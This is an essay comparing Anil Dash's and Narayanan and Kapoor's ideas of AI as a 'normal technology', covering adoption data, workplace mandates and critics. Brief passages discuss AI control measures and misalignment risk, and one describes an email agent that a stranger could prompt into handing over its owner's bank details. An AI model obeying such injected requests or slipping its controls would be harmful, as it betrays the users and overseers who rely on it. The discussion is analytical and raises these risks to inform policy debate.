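# Anil Dash and the idea of AI as a normal technology

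## What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal technology"

Anil Dash is an American technology entrepreneur and blogger who thinks the AI industry oversells its products and pushes them on people who didn't ask for them. Since October 2025 he has called AI a "normal technology", a phrase he took from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor but uses in a narrower sense than they do.

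The phrase comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it on 15 April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against a view shared by AI's keenest supporters and its most frightened critics, that AI resembles a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps one day superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Two weeks earlier, another group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a research lab develops superintelligence within a few years, and commentators have compared the two ever since.

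Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" to say that people should treat it as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They also apply the word "normal" to electricity and the internet, so it cannot mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they add that it does not mean mundane or predictable either. Few people foresaw the social effects of cars and social media, and chatbots are already having social effects, such as the spread of AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to encourage in some users. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their title would ideally have been "AI as Technology", but that would not have told readers that they were offering an alternative to treating AI as an exception.

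### Description, prediction and prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor use the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction, and a prescription. They describe present AI as a tool and see little benefit in thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence. They predict that AI will remain a tool for the foreseeable future and that its largest effects will arrive gradually. They also argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

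A reader can accept any of these without the others. Someone may agree that today's chatbots are tools but expect the AI of 2035 to be something else. Another reader may think the forecast is far too slow and insist for that reason that people keep control. The journalist Derek Thompson divides the thesis differently in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that he agrees with them about jobs, citing average growth, unemployment below five percent, and rising employment even in occupations that looked vulnerable. But they say he considers AI abnormal where cyberattacks and biological weapons are concerned, and would let governments keep some products off the market.

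Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this kind of split. They say in the guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so someone can coherently accept one without the other. But they also warn there that anyone who mixes their view with that of *AI 2027* may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The two remarks are compatible if the warning is about causes rather than conclusions. They regard the core of the thesis as a long causal chain between a more capable model and any effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and people have a chance to intervene at each link in the chain.

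### Why they expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society. They divide the process into stages, each with a limit on how fast it can happen. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns these methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion, the slowest stage, happens as working processes, organisations, laws and norms change to let people get the full benefit.

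The first delay comes in turning a method into a product that works. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of bar exam candidates, but the exam rewards recall, which language models are good at, and tests little of lawyers' daily work. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary whose draft Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed, quotes their medical example. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Developers often discover such failures only after a product is in use, so each round of improvement has to wait until the previous one has been deployed.

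Narayanan has since tried to measure this gap. In a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he pointed out that an AI agent with "70% accuracy" might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks or fail at random on three tasks in ten. A business can automate those tasks with the first kind of agent but can do very little with the second. Standard benchmarks give both the same score. Across roughly two years of models from three leading companies, his team found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

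Narayanan and Kapoor take their adoption figures from a survey which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, though most of them used it rarely. They stress that this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by at most 0.875 percentage points. They also question the survey's comparison with the personal computer, which had reached only 20% of adults after three years, because computers were expensive while chatbots cost little or nothing to try. The comparison also leaves out how many hours people spend using either.

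The economists who ran the survey read their results differently. In a later version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they report that by late 2024 about 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, that it assisted between 1% and 7% of work hours, and that it had spread faster than either the personal computer or the internet. Both readings are fair, because one counts users and the other counts hours. The data are two years old and predate the wide use of coding agents, which are LLM-based programs that carry out a software task over many steps without a person directing each one. They are better evidence that trying a tool differs from relying on it than of how far AI has spread today.

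Narayanan compares the last stage to the electrification of factories. Early factories ran on one large steam engine, which drove every machine through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners swapped the steam engine for an electric one and gained little. Narayanan says the gains came once owners understood that they could bring electric power to each machine, and so rearrange the whole building around the assembly line. That meant new ways of training, hiring and firing workers, and new labour laws, and the process took 40 years. He thinks AI has to go through the same process, and that by July 2026 it had not really started, even in software engineering.

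Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI feels faster. They first attributed the feeling to a bias, since any change looks bigger to people living through it, but in the guide they say they were wrong. Dial-up internet spread slowly as prices fell, so people had time to learn. A new AI feature reaches hundreds of millions of people at once, and they must keep deciding whether to use it while others warn that refusing means falling behind. In their account, the pressure to adopt AI is real even though adoption is slow. Dash objects to this pressure.

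### Who stays in control

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more advanced and a growing share of human work consists of telling it what to do and checking the result. Narayanan compares the office worker of that future to a crane operator, who stays in charge of the machine that does the lifting. He and Kapoor expect people to stay in control mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They also want regulation to reinforce that incentive.

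Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent, partly because of how they understand human ability. Modern people are almost identical genetically to their remote ancestors but have vastly more power over their surroundings, thanks to accumulated learning and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they compare an AI acting alone with people who use AI. An AI that outperforms an unaided human brain does not necessarily outperform those people.

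The rest of the reasoning is that many real-world tasks involve so much chance that nobody can do much better than trained people do now. Forecasting the weather a year ahead is the extreme case. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. Outsiders can check both predictions. But even if both hold, speed and numbers might matter more than insight. *Lab vs. Life* raises the counterargument that millions of copies of an excellent researcher, working at computer speed, could change a great deal without any of them being superhuman.

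Narayanan and Kapoor's position on safety follows from treating control as something people impose on AI from outside. Most researchers who worry about superintelligence want alignment, which means building AI whose goals match people's. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely on limits that work whatever the system's goals are: tests before deployment, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, no more access than the job requires, and simpler, more trusted AI systems that monitor the complicated ones. They write in the guide that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". This is the boldest claim in their work, and the evidence about electricity and work hours does not support it.

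### Risks, and resilience as the answer

*AI as Normal Technology* covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor treat accidents and much of misalignment as control problems of the kind just described, which firms have strong commercial reasons to solve. They also expect AI, even without malfunction or misuse, to bring the systemic harms that earlier technologies brought to capitalist societies, including inequality.

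Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that misuse is a harder problem for their view. Slow diffusion offers no protection against it, because an attacker can cause harm with a new tool the day it becomes available, while a hospital needs years to reorganise itself around one. The danger depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse through the model itself. In *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, they liken building an AI model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

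They therefore prefer resilience to nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who can build or hold powerful models. Nonproliferation has worked for nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck in AI. The techniques are widely known, and open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run, trail the best closed ones by months. To keep limiting access, a government would have to license model releases and restrict open-weight models, then tighten the rules with each advance. Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose every restriction. They regard US export controls on chips as a modest measure, and testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

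Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their software automatically and learned to patch it quickly, without anyone restricting access to computers. Automated tools that find vulnerabilities far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and they have come to be used mainly for defense. Kapoor and Narayanan want the same effort for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, along with better screening of orders for synthetic biological material.

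Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the earlier transition was rough, with 15-year-olds taking down leading shopping sites, and that this one will not go smoothly by default. They also admit that resilience depends on many agencies legislating, spending and cooperating, which the US federal government is bad at. That is a serious weakness in a policy whose main selling point is that it needs only ordinary government. A president can order parts of nonproliferation immediately, though that approach may be brittle.

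### The thesis in 2026, and the case of AI that can do everything

Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the thesis, and their 2026 essays mostly apply it to fields such as software engineering and legal services. But they now give more prominence to a condition about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own, better successors. In September 2025 they presented the framework as valid even if AI learned to improve itself, and admitted only in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. Narayanan opened the July 2026 keynote by calling the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as the example. He added that he was not very worried about it.

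The condition matters because the comparison with electricity has a limit. Electric motors replaced muscle, and people moved to mental work. If AI can eventually do everything a person can do, there may be no comparable work to move to. AI could also take over the slow work of adaptation, by redesigning the factory as well as powering it. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum noticed in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* that Narayanan himself seems to expect steady progress towards systems that can replace people in much of what they do. If so, the contributor wrote, "normal" is "just the wrong word for this".

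Narayanan answers that people conflate several achievements that do not imply one another: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. Even if a lab reached self-improvement next year, a new drug would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. Regulation, and knowledge that professionals have never written down, would cause similar delays. For the longer run, he argues that a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people is already a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the AI is aligned, and that people should prevent it through law and politics.

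The point about clinical trials is a good reason to doubt a sudden transformation, but it does not show that the completed transformation would resemble electrification, because AI could still replace human work slowly. At that stage the thesis depends entirely on its prescription, and therefore on whether firms and governments would keep people in charge when a competitor did not. Narayanan and Kapoor say from the start that they do not know what comes after the world they describe.

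## How Anil Dash took up the phrase and what he means by it

Dash had been criticising LLMs for more than two years before he borrowed the phrase, and at first he hardly counted them as technology. In *Today's AI is unreasonable* (June 2023), he argued that engineers need systems they can reason about. If a program always responds to the same input in the same way, a programmer can reproduce a fault, find its cause and build other software on top of the program. An LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time, for reasons nobody can trace. Dash wrote that nobody could make a falsifiable claim about such a system. He advised readers to treat it like an unreasonable person in power, by setting firm boundaries and being ready to walk away.

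### Three statements, October 2025 to February 2026

In *The Majority AI View*, published on 17 October 2025, Dash wrote that nearly everyone who does technical work in the industry thinks LLMs are useful but that companies overhype them, force them on everyone and ignore valid criticism. In this shared view, that makes it hard to concentrate on the legitimate uses. Dash wrote that these workers want people to treat AI as a "normal technology", a phrase he credited to Narayanan and Kapoor.

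Dash came closest to defining the phrase when he said that AI should face the same critiques, controls, skepticism and care as any other technology. He used none of the essay's material on stages of diffusion or the limits of superintelligence. His own version, which he admitted was angrier and less eloquent, was that people should stop being "creepy and weird" about AI.

Dash explained his view at more length on 23 December, on the podcast of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers whose board he used to sit on. In *Settle down, nerds. AI is a normal technology*, he called LLMs a breakthrough and perhaps a step change, but placed them in a line of machine learning research that goes back half a century. He said they let people instruct a computer in ordinary language far better than earlier tools did, which opens programming to many people who could never do it before.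 Dash has not worked as a coder for many years, and he said LLMs had made it a joy again to build things in a few free hours at the weekend.

Dash objected to using LLMs where conventional code does the job better. He gave the example of a small script that runs reliably for six years until a boss demands that someone add an LLM to it. The new version costs more, behaves less predictably and is harder to debug. Dash would rather combine the two kinds of tool, using an LLM to help write a program and ordinary security scanners to check it.

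The 2023 complaint therefore fits his later use of "normal", but only after some adjustment. He still thinks unpredictability is a defect in any job that needs the same result every time, but he now treats it as a reason to keep LLMs away from those jobs rather than to reject them altogether. His later recommendation to test LLMs conflicts with the old post's view that nobody could make a falsifiable claim about one, because testing requires such claims.

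Dash defined the phrase on 20 February 2026 in *The AI-Panic Cycle*, an episode of The Atlantic's podcast Galaxy Brain. When the host, Charlie Warzel, asked him what a normal technology is, Dash said it is one people evaluate on its own merits and by its "suitability to task". They try it on a job they have to do, and it passes or fails. He said programmers usually do this formally, by writing their criteria for success as a set of tests before they try the tool. If it passes 80% of them, it may have some potential, and if it passes none, it is the wrong tool. Warzel apparently suggested email as an example of a normal technology, and Dash accepted it. Dash added the spreadsheet, which people took up without anyone forcing them to, though they would object if a boss ordered them to write their emails in one.

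In the same conversation, Dash conceded that coding agents were a real advance, though he regarded most of the industry's announcements over the previous several years as noise about small improvements. Programmers using agents no longer have to ask for one block of code at a time, and Dash said that since about November 2025 the agents had succeeded at discrete tasks more often than not. Another developer, Willison (2026), dated the change to the same month, when new models from OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to make many much harder coding problems solvable. The concession weakens Dash's position very little, since a better tool would be expected to pass more tests.

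### How the two definitions differ

Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's three statements, that AI is a tool and that its largest effects will arrive gradually, are true or false regardless of how people behave towards chatbots. Dash's definition does depend on people's behavior. He calls a technology normal when people choose it for its results at a particular job. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is already a normal technology. Taken literally, Dash's definition means that it is not yet one, because he says managers are buying it without knowing what it is for.

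Dash therefore takes up mainly the prescription, and only part of it, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want to keep people in control of far more advanced systems. He agrees with their description, too. On the Stack Overflow podcast he stressed that an LLM is software, and that its conversational interface misleads people into seeing it as a person. But he makes little use of the forecast. He said on the podcast that the tools become more capable every day. When companies say that today's AI is the worst it will ever be, he replies that products sometimes get worse. That is a fair warning to customers, but not an estimate of how quickly AI will spread or where its abilities will stop.

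Dash also has different opponents from Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue with people who expect superintelligence. He argues with executives who want AI in everything and with investors who have spent so much on LLMs that they now have to find uses for them. He compares today's bosses to those who read about the programming language Java on a plane 30 years ago and came home demanding it, though he says Java could at least do the job. In *Talking through the tech reckoning* (2026), his summary of the Galaxy Brain conversation a few days later, Dash left out the definition and wrote instead about the largest companies' claim that their products are inevitable.

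Comparing AI to office software works well in an argument with a boss, because everyone can see why an order to write emails in a spreadsheet is foolish. But electricity is a better comparison for a general-purpose technology. Dash's test measures how well a tool does a job as it now stands, so it leaves out any gains that depend on changing the job. A factory owner who had applied the test to the first electric engine would have found the engine hardly better than steam at driving the same belts, and might have stopped before rearranging the building.

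Comparing AI to email also makes it sound less disruptive than comparing it to electricity would, although Dash says he does not want to diminish the technology.

### The test applied to OpenAI's agents

OpenAI has published figures on its own research that are well suited to trying out Dash's test. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimated how often the company's agents complete tasks without human help. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and 25% for writing the software that delivers a finished model's answers to users.

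Suppose a manager at a similar company has to decide where to use such agents. The overall figure of 46% is not much help, because it averages over tasks on which the agents perform very differently. Under Dash's test, the manager would judge each job separately and set the criterion for success in advance. If the criterion is finishing without help, the agents come close to Dash's 80% mark at monitoring training runs, so they have potential there. They fail three times in four at writing serving code, so the manager should not leave them to do it alone. Neither a ban on agents nor a rule that everyone must use them for everything would suit both jobs.

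A different criterion could reverse both verdicts. Bad code may do very little harm if automatic tests catch it before release, and an engineer may be glad of a draft that needs repair. A missed fault in a training run could waste a lot of computing time, so 79% may be too low. Price matters too, since OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. In Dash's own example, an agent with access to someone's email can compile a useful list of every message that still needs a reply, but the same access may let a stranger email the agent and ask for the owner's bank details. The agent would pass if judged only on whether the list is complete, but not if security were also a criterion.

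The test can't be used to predict where the technology is heading. OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. A manager who rejected the agents in the spring had good reason to try them again in the autumn, and Dash's method allows that. But a student deciding which skills to learn, or a legislature considering whether a law will still make sense in three years, needs a forecast, and today's passes and fails can't provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a forecast, which may turn out to be wrong, while Dash's definition doesn't depend on one.

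### Does nearly everyone in tech agree?

Dash has given different estimates of how many people in tech share his view. In October 2025 he wrote that "virtually 100%" of the tech experts he talked to felt as he did. In December he put the figure at 99.9% of the coders, product people and designers he talked to. By February 2026 he claimed only a majority, but of all tech workers, excluding managers and owners.

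The first two statements describe his own conversations, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but they are poor evidence about the industry as a whole. Dash has worked in tech for over 25 years, used to run a software company and criticises the AI industry in public, so people who share his doubts are more likely to bring them to him. He does not say how many people he talked to or how he came to talk to them.

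Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, the newest large one, collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026). Of the 14,428 people who answered a question about their attitude to using AI tools at work, 62% were favorable, about half of them very favorable. Another 15% were neutral and just under 22% were unfavorable. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), by the software training company Ardan Labs, reports that 83% of the survey's respondents use at least one AI tool in their work. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) adds that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so every day.

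Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that these respondents chose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so they are not a random sample. Fewer than half of them answered the question about attitudes. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share using AI tools at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. These figures are hard to compare with those for 2026 because the question changed. Until 2025 it was about AI tools in the respondent's "development process", and in 2026 it was about AI tools or agents in any role at work.

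On trust, Stack Overflow asked how much people trust the output of AI tools or agents as part of their workflow. The 14,304 answers divide as follows:

| Answer, in shortened form | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
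| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express any trust, gets 87%, and contrasts that with 31% the year before. The contrast is misleading because the 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk work. In 2025 respondents could say that they actively distrusted AI tools, and CIO Dive reported that more of them chose distrust than trust. Developers may well trust AI more than they did, but the new answer choices probably account for much of the increase.

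The 2026 results support the first part of Dash's majority view, that LLMs are useful. They also suggest that many developers already judge AI by how well it suits each task. Ardan Labs reports that about 75% of respondents rated it useful or very useful for implementing software, but only 35% said the same for communication. According to Stack Overflow, 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, and only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

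The rest of Dash's view is harder to check because none of these survey questions covers hype or employers forcing tools on their staff. A programmer who is very favorable to coding agents may still think executives talk nonsense about them, so the survey does not refute Dash. But he described workers' feelings about AI as extraordinarily consistent, which is hard to reconcile with a profession in which 32% are very favorable to using it and more than a fifth are unfavorable.

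The smaller claim that most tech workers have mixed feelings about AI has better support. Segal and Rachitsky (2026), in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, asked tech workers how AI had changed the way they see themselves as professionals. Some 49% felt "amplified", 27% said their role was changing in a way neither clearly good nor bad, and 19% felt either destabilized or diminished. Yet 77% chose at least one positive and one negative emotion about AI. Although 82% said it made them measurably more productive, many worried about the quality of the work. This sounds much like the moderate majority Dash describes, but Segal and Rachitsky's main finding is that the workforce is splitting in two.

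Dash wrote in October 2025 that outsiders rarely hear this view because workers and mid-level managers fear damaging their careers if they are not seen as uncritical supporters of AI, especially after companies have laid off hundreds of thousands of technical staff. On the Stack Overflow podcast, he said he had wanted to write something that people in that position could pass on to their bosses.

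These doubts were already public, though. In July 2025, less than three months before Dash's post, Stack Overflow announced its previous survey, with over 49,000 responses, under the headline *Stack Overflow's 2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). CIO Dive reported from the same survey that positive sentiment had dropped by ten percentage points. People who express doubts in a survey might still say nothing in a meeting with their manager.

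In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, four in ten respondents worried about losing their job, but only 22% worried about losing it to AI, while 51% worried that employers would expect more work for the same pay. These figures don't show whether Dash's explanation is right, because someone can fear a layoff and still complain loudly about a chatbot. To test it, a survey would have to ask people whether they hide their opinion of AI at work. For now the evidence is what people have told Dash in private. Their accounts are plausible at companies that are cutting staff, but they are weak evidence of how common the silence is.

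## Forced adoption, refusal and Dash's alternative

Dash has better evidence for another part of the majority view, that companies force AI on people, because chief executives have put their orders in writing. He quoted two of their memos in *"AI-first" is the new Return To Office* (Dash, 2025) in April 2025, half a year before he took up Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase. He argued that people adopt good tools freely, but bosses and software companies are pushing AI on workers and users, so something must be wrong with the products or with how companies sell them.

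### Do people take up good tools freely?

Dash worked in offices when spreadsheets, email and the web arrived, and he recalls that nobody had to fill in forms to prove they were using them. Nielsen (2025), in *"AI-first" is the new Return To Office*, a comment on Dash's post, describes employers who blocked a tool that staff wanted. At some companies, corporate security and compliance standards kept Nielsen from getting the design program Figma for a team.

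However, Dash chose examples that suit his argument, since spreadsheets and email help the person who uses them almost at once. Employers have also imposed software that few workers would have picked, such as systems for filing expenses and recording hours, and even email stopped being optional once the rest of the office relied on it. The bosses in Dash's own story who came home demanding Java did much the same 30 years ago. In factories, owners decided when to bring in electric motors, and machine operators had little say. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) draws on the historian David Noble, who described how corporate and military interests shaped computer-based automation in post-war America.

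Useful tools can also fail to spread. Willison (2024) quotes Rachel Coldicutt's observation that most workplaces give people no incentive to cut their workload so much that they put their job at risk, or to take on more responsibility for the same pay. A worker who finds that AI does half the job has good reason to keep quiet about it. An employer may then have to order workers to use a tool that works, because only the employer benefits from it.

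How useful people find AI also depends on practice. In reply to a critic who thinks people use AI mainly because managers make them, the programmer Armin Ronacher reports "astonishingly positive" results, which he attributes to learning over time how to use the tools. If that is typical, someone who tries a coding agent for only an afternoon will underrate it. Dash's claim therefore holds best for tools whose benefits users see quickly.

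### The evidence of compulsion

Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, wrote in one of the memos that it would "add AI usage questions to our performance and peer review questionnaire". Luis von Ahn of the language-learning company Duolingo was more moderate and did not expect AI to replace his employees, but he too made AI use part of performance reviews. In *The quiet AI dissenters*, Kim describes talking to a handful of people whose employers were in effect forcing them to use AI for everything, and suspects that many workers, perhaps most, are in the same position.

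Two memos and a handful of conversations show that some employers require AI, but not how many do. The memos also predate the coding agents that Dash considers a real advance, so an employer who issued the same order today would be requiring a much better tool.

Both memos reward people for using AI, whether or not it improves their work. Once a company scores its staff on AI use, they will use it, and its usage figures no longer show whether the tool helps. This is the best part of Dash's case, and it holds however common these orders are and whatever happened with email. Dash proposed what he called a more normal policy. The IT department would check a set of LLM tools for security, reliability and compliance with the company's standards on copyright and the environment. Staff could then use the tools if they thought it would help, and report back on whether it did.

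Software companies push AI on their customers by building it into products people already have. Dash takes this as a sign that the makers lack the confidence to let users choose. It is weak evidence, since a company would also want to put a good product in front of as many people as possible. Dash recalls that millions of people used Internet Explorer, an insecure, buggy browser, because it came with their computer. That example shows that people will use a bad product if it is the default, but not that making a product the default is a sign that it's bad.

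### More than a billion users

More than a billion people now use AI, and Dash acknowledges that employers did not force all of them to. In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted in September, he said LLM apps topped the app stores nearly every day because individuals were choosing to download them, though he attributed much of AI's spread to bundling. Two months later, in *I know you don't want them to want AI, but…*, Dash (2025) described raising the subject at a festival held by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. People often answered that employers and software companies were forcing AI on everyone. He agreed, but added that hundreds of millions of people were also visiting the AI companies' websites "of their own volition".

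This rules out the strongest conclusion someone might draw from forced use, that the products are useless, but Dash has never held that view. His complaint about how companies sell AI still applies, because a person can like a chatbot and resent finding one in every program.

In June 2026, Dash wrote in *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over* (Dash, 2026) that millions of people dislike using LLMs from Big AI, his term for the largest commercial AI companies, but end up using them anyway. Even people born this century, who object most strongly, use some AI tools. He attributed this partly to the power these companies have over people's devices and the tools they need for work. In August he wrote that stigma rarely stops people from using AI and mostly makes them quieter about it. Dash uses AI himself, and in July he published a file of instructions (Dash, 2026) that helps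 tools such as Anthropic's Claude produce better business documents.

Reluctant use is still some evidence that a product is useful, since people don't usually put up with guilt for something that gives them nothing. Dash's explanation would be impossible to refute if he treated every user as coerced, but he grants that hundreds of millions choose to use AI freely. However, he offers no way to tell them apart from the rest. The headline user count doesn't separate the two groups either, because it counts someone who opens a chatbot for fun the same as a clerk whose employer requires it. Better evidence would be how many people pay for AI with their own money, or keep using it after an employer drops the requirement.

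### Who chooses and who gains

Narayanan and Kapoor would not expect these orders to achieve much quickly, because reorganising work takes years. Suppose a company required everyone to use AI in 2025 and saw little benefit by the end of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the company had not yet reorganised its work. Dash could say that AI was the wrong tool for many of the jobs, and that nobody had asked the people who knew the work. Both explanations could be right, and one way to test them would be to compare teams in the same company that chose the tools with teams that had to use them.

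Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned here with how long reorganisation takes. Dash also asks who inside the organisation made the decision and who benefits. A company could reorganise successfully and still use the changes to make its staff work harder for the same pay.

Lee Vinsel, who studies how people adopt technology, sees nothing unusual in the way AI has spread. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026), the published version of remarks he made to a meeting of historians in November, describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people learn. Hype gets people to experiment, and early adopters show others what is possible, but most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and affordable. In the end they trust their own experience more than the hype, and they stop using gadgets that don't work.

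Vinsel's model accounts for the compulsion Dash complains about by treating managers as the real adopters of a tool they impose. But managers don't have the same experience of the tool as the people who use it all day, so they may keep paying for something their staff would have stopped using. Vinsel says he simplified this to keep the talk short, and that people experience a technology differently when someone forces it on them.

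### Shame and refusal

Many of AI's critics have responded by stigmatizing its use. Dash (2026), in *Why shaming people about AI slop isn't enough to stop Big AI*, agrees with many of their objections but thinks the tactic cannot work. People are half-embarrassed to admit that they still use Facebook, but the company earns as much from them as from users who feel no shame. The #DeleteUber campaign briefly frightened Uber's leaders, but they adapted and most people forgot about the outrage. Dash concludes that investors and chief executives have "priced the costs of shame into their business plans".

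Stigma can work, despite these two failures. Campaigns against smoking used it to some effect, with help from taxes and bans. The Uber case suggests pressure works as long as people keep it up. Dash also concedes that stigma has been fairly effective in the arts, where fan communities firmly enforce a consensus against AI-generated work. So his argument is only that shame won't hurt the largest companies, which is easier to defend than the claim that it changes nothing.

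Watters, who writes about education and technology, argues for refusing AI. She responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in a talk on 23 November 2026, part of a California State University series on AI in education. She notes that they used to call much of AI "snake oil" and asks what changed. In her view, AI still doesn't work as advertised, so perhaps people have become used to the deception. She also thinks that calling AI normal presents it as the latest step in unstoppable progress. Noble argued that engineers have to satisfy owners and government agencies to practise their profession, so they are not independent agents of progress. Watters thinks the message that people have no choice is false and serves the interests of those owners and agencies.

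Watters admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and in places it is. She takes "normal" to mean mundane, a meaning that Narayanan and Kapoor expressly reject in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They also don't think the outcome is inevitable, since much of their work is about how people should shape it. It is harder to answer the argument she takes from Noble, that a technology can be as normal as electricity and still develop in the direction that suits whoever pays for it.

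Shah, He and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Educational Technology*, find that optimism about technology is the default in education, even among people who believe technology can worsen inequality, and that few regard refusal as a legitimate response. Dash has a good argument against scolding people, but it doesn't count against a school that declines to buy a chatbot without shaming any pupils. His examples, Facebook and Uber, involve individuals deciding one at a time, so they offer little evidence of what happens when an institution refuses. His own model policy also lets every worker decline the tools.

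Dash's main reply to critics is that refusing AI does nothing for people who keep using ChatGPT. He points out that Firefox's early supporters built a browser that blocked pop-up advertisements instead of mocking Internet Explorer's users for getting them. He would like Mozilla to protect AI users' privacy in the same way, and to include a single switch to turn off every AI feature. The blogger Rodrigo Ghedin, whose criticism of Mozilla had prompted Dash's post, disagreed in Manual do Usuário's *Reply to Anil Dash*. Ghedin uses generative AI daily but doesn't want an assistant built into the browser, which he compares to building Facebook into one in the early 2010s. He thinks people might choose Firefox because it was the only browser without an AI assistant nagging them.

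### "Good" AI and CorridorKey

Dash wants to offer people an option between using Big AI and using no AI at all. *What Would "Good" AI Look Like?* (Dash, 2025) listed six traits of an acceptable system, partly as a thought experiment. In April 2026, he thought he had found such a system in CorridorKey, a tool made by the popular YouTube video studio Corridor Digital, and he praised it in *(One) Good AI Is Here* (Dash, 2026).

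CorridorKey removes the green background from footage so that an artist can put something else behind the actor. This is hard at the edges, because a pixel showing a strand of hair mixes the hair's colour with the green of the screen. Older software separates the two poorly, so artists spend hours repairing the result by hand. Niko Pueringer, a co-founder of the studio who is not a software developer, trained a neural network to work out the true colour and transparency of every pixel.

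Real footage could not supply the right answers for training, because nobody knows the exact colour of a half-transparent pixel. According to AI Central's *The Artisan's Advantage*, Pueringer's team created the scenes on a computer instead. They wrote programs that produced thousands of variations in objects, lighting and camera settings, and recorded the correct colour and transparency for each. During training, Pueringer placed the network's output on backgrounds of random colours, so that leftover green that would be invisible against green showed up against orange or grey as an error for the network to correct.

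Corridor Digital released the tool in early March 2026, according to *CorridorKey AI*. The instructions published with *CorridorKey* called for a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, which few home computers have. Dash reports that within days volunteers had made the tool much easier to use and had cut its hardware requirements enough for it to run on ordinary desktop computers. Others adapted it for Apple machines and, according to FCP Cafe's *Frequently Asked Questions*, for standard editing programs. Two weeks after the release, Pueringer announced that he would also publish the training data.

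CorridorKey meets much of Dash's 2025 list, with some exceptions:

| Trait | What Dash asked for | CorridorKey |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Training data from people who agreed to its use | The studio made its own footage, but started from a network trained on other people's photographs |
| No hallucinations | A system that avoids false content or labels it | Writes no text, though it can misjudge an edge |
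| Green | Clear information on energy use | Runs on the user's own computer; Dash gives no energy figures |
| Open source | The Open Source Initiative's definition, beyond published weights | Published code and weights, with limits on commercial use |
| Community-led | A cooperative, open-source collective or similar | Volunteers improve it, and the studio sets the licence |
| Accessible | Available across devices, countries and abilities | Free, and less demanding than at its release |

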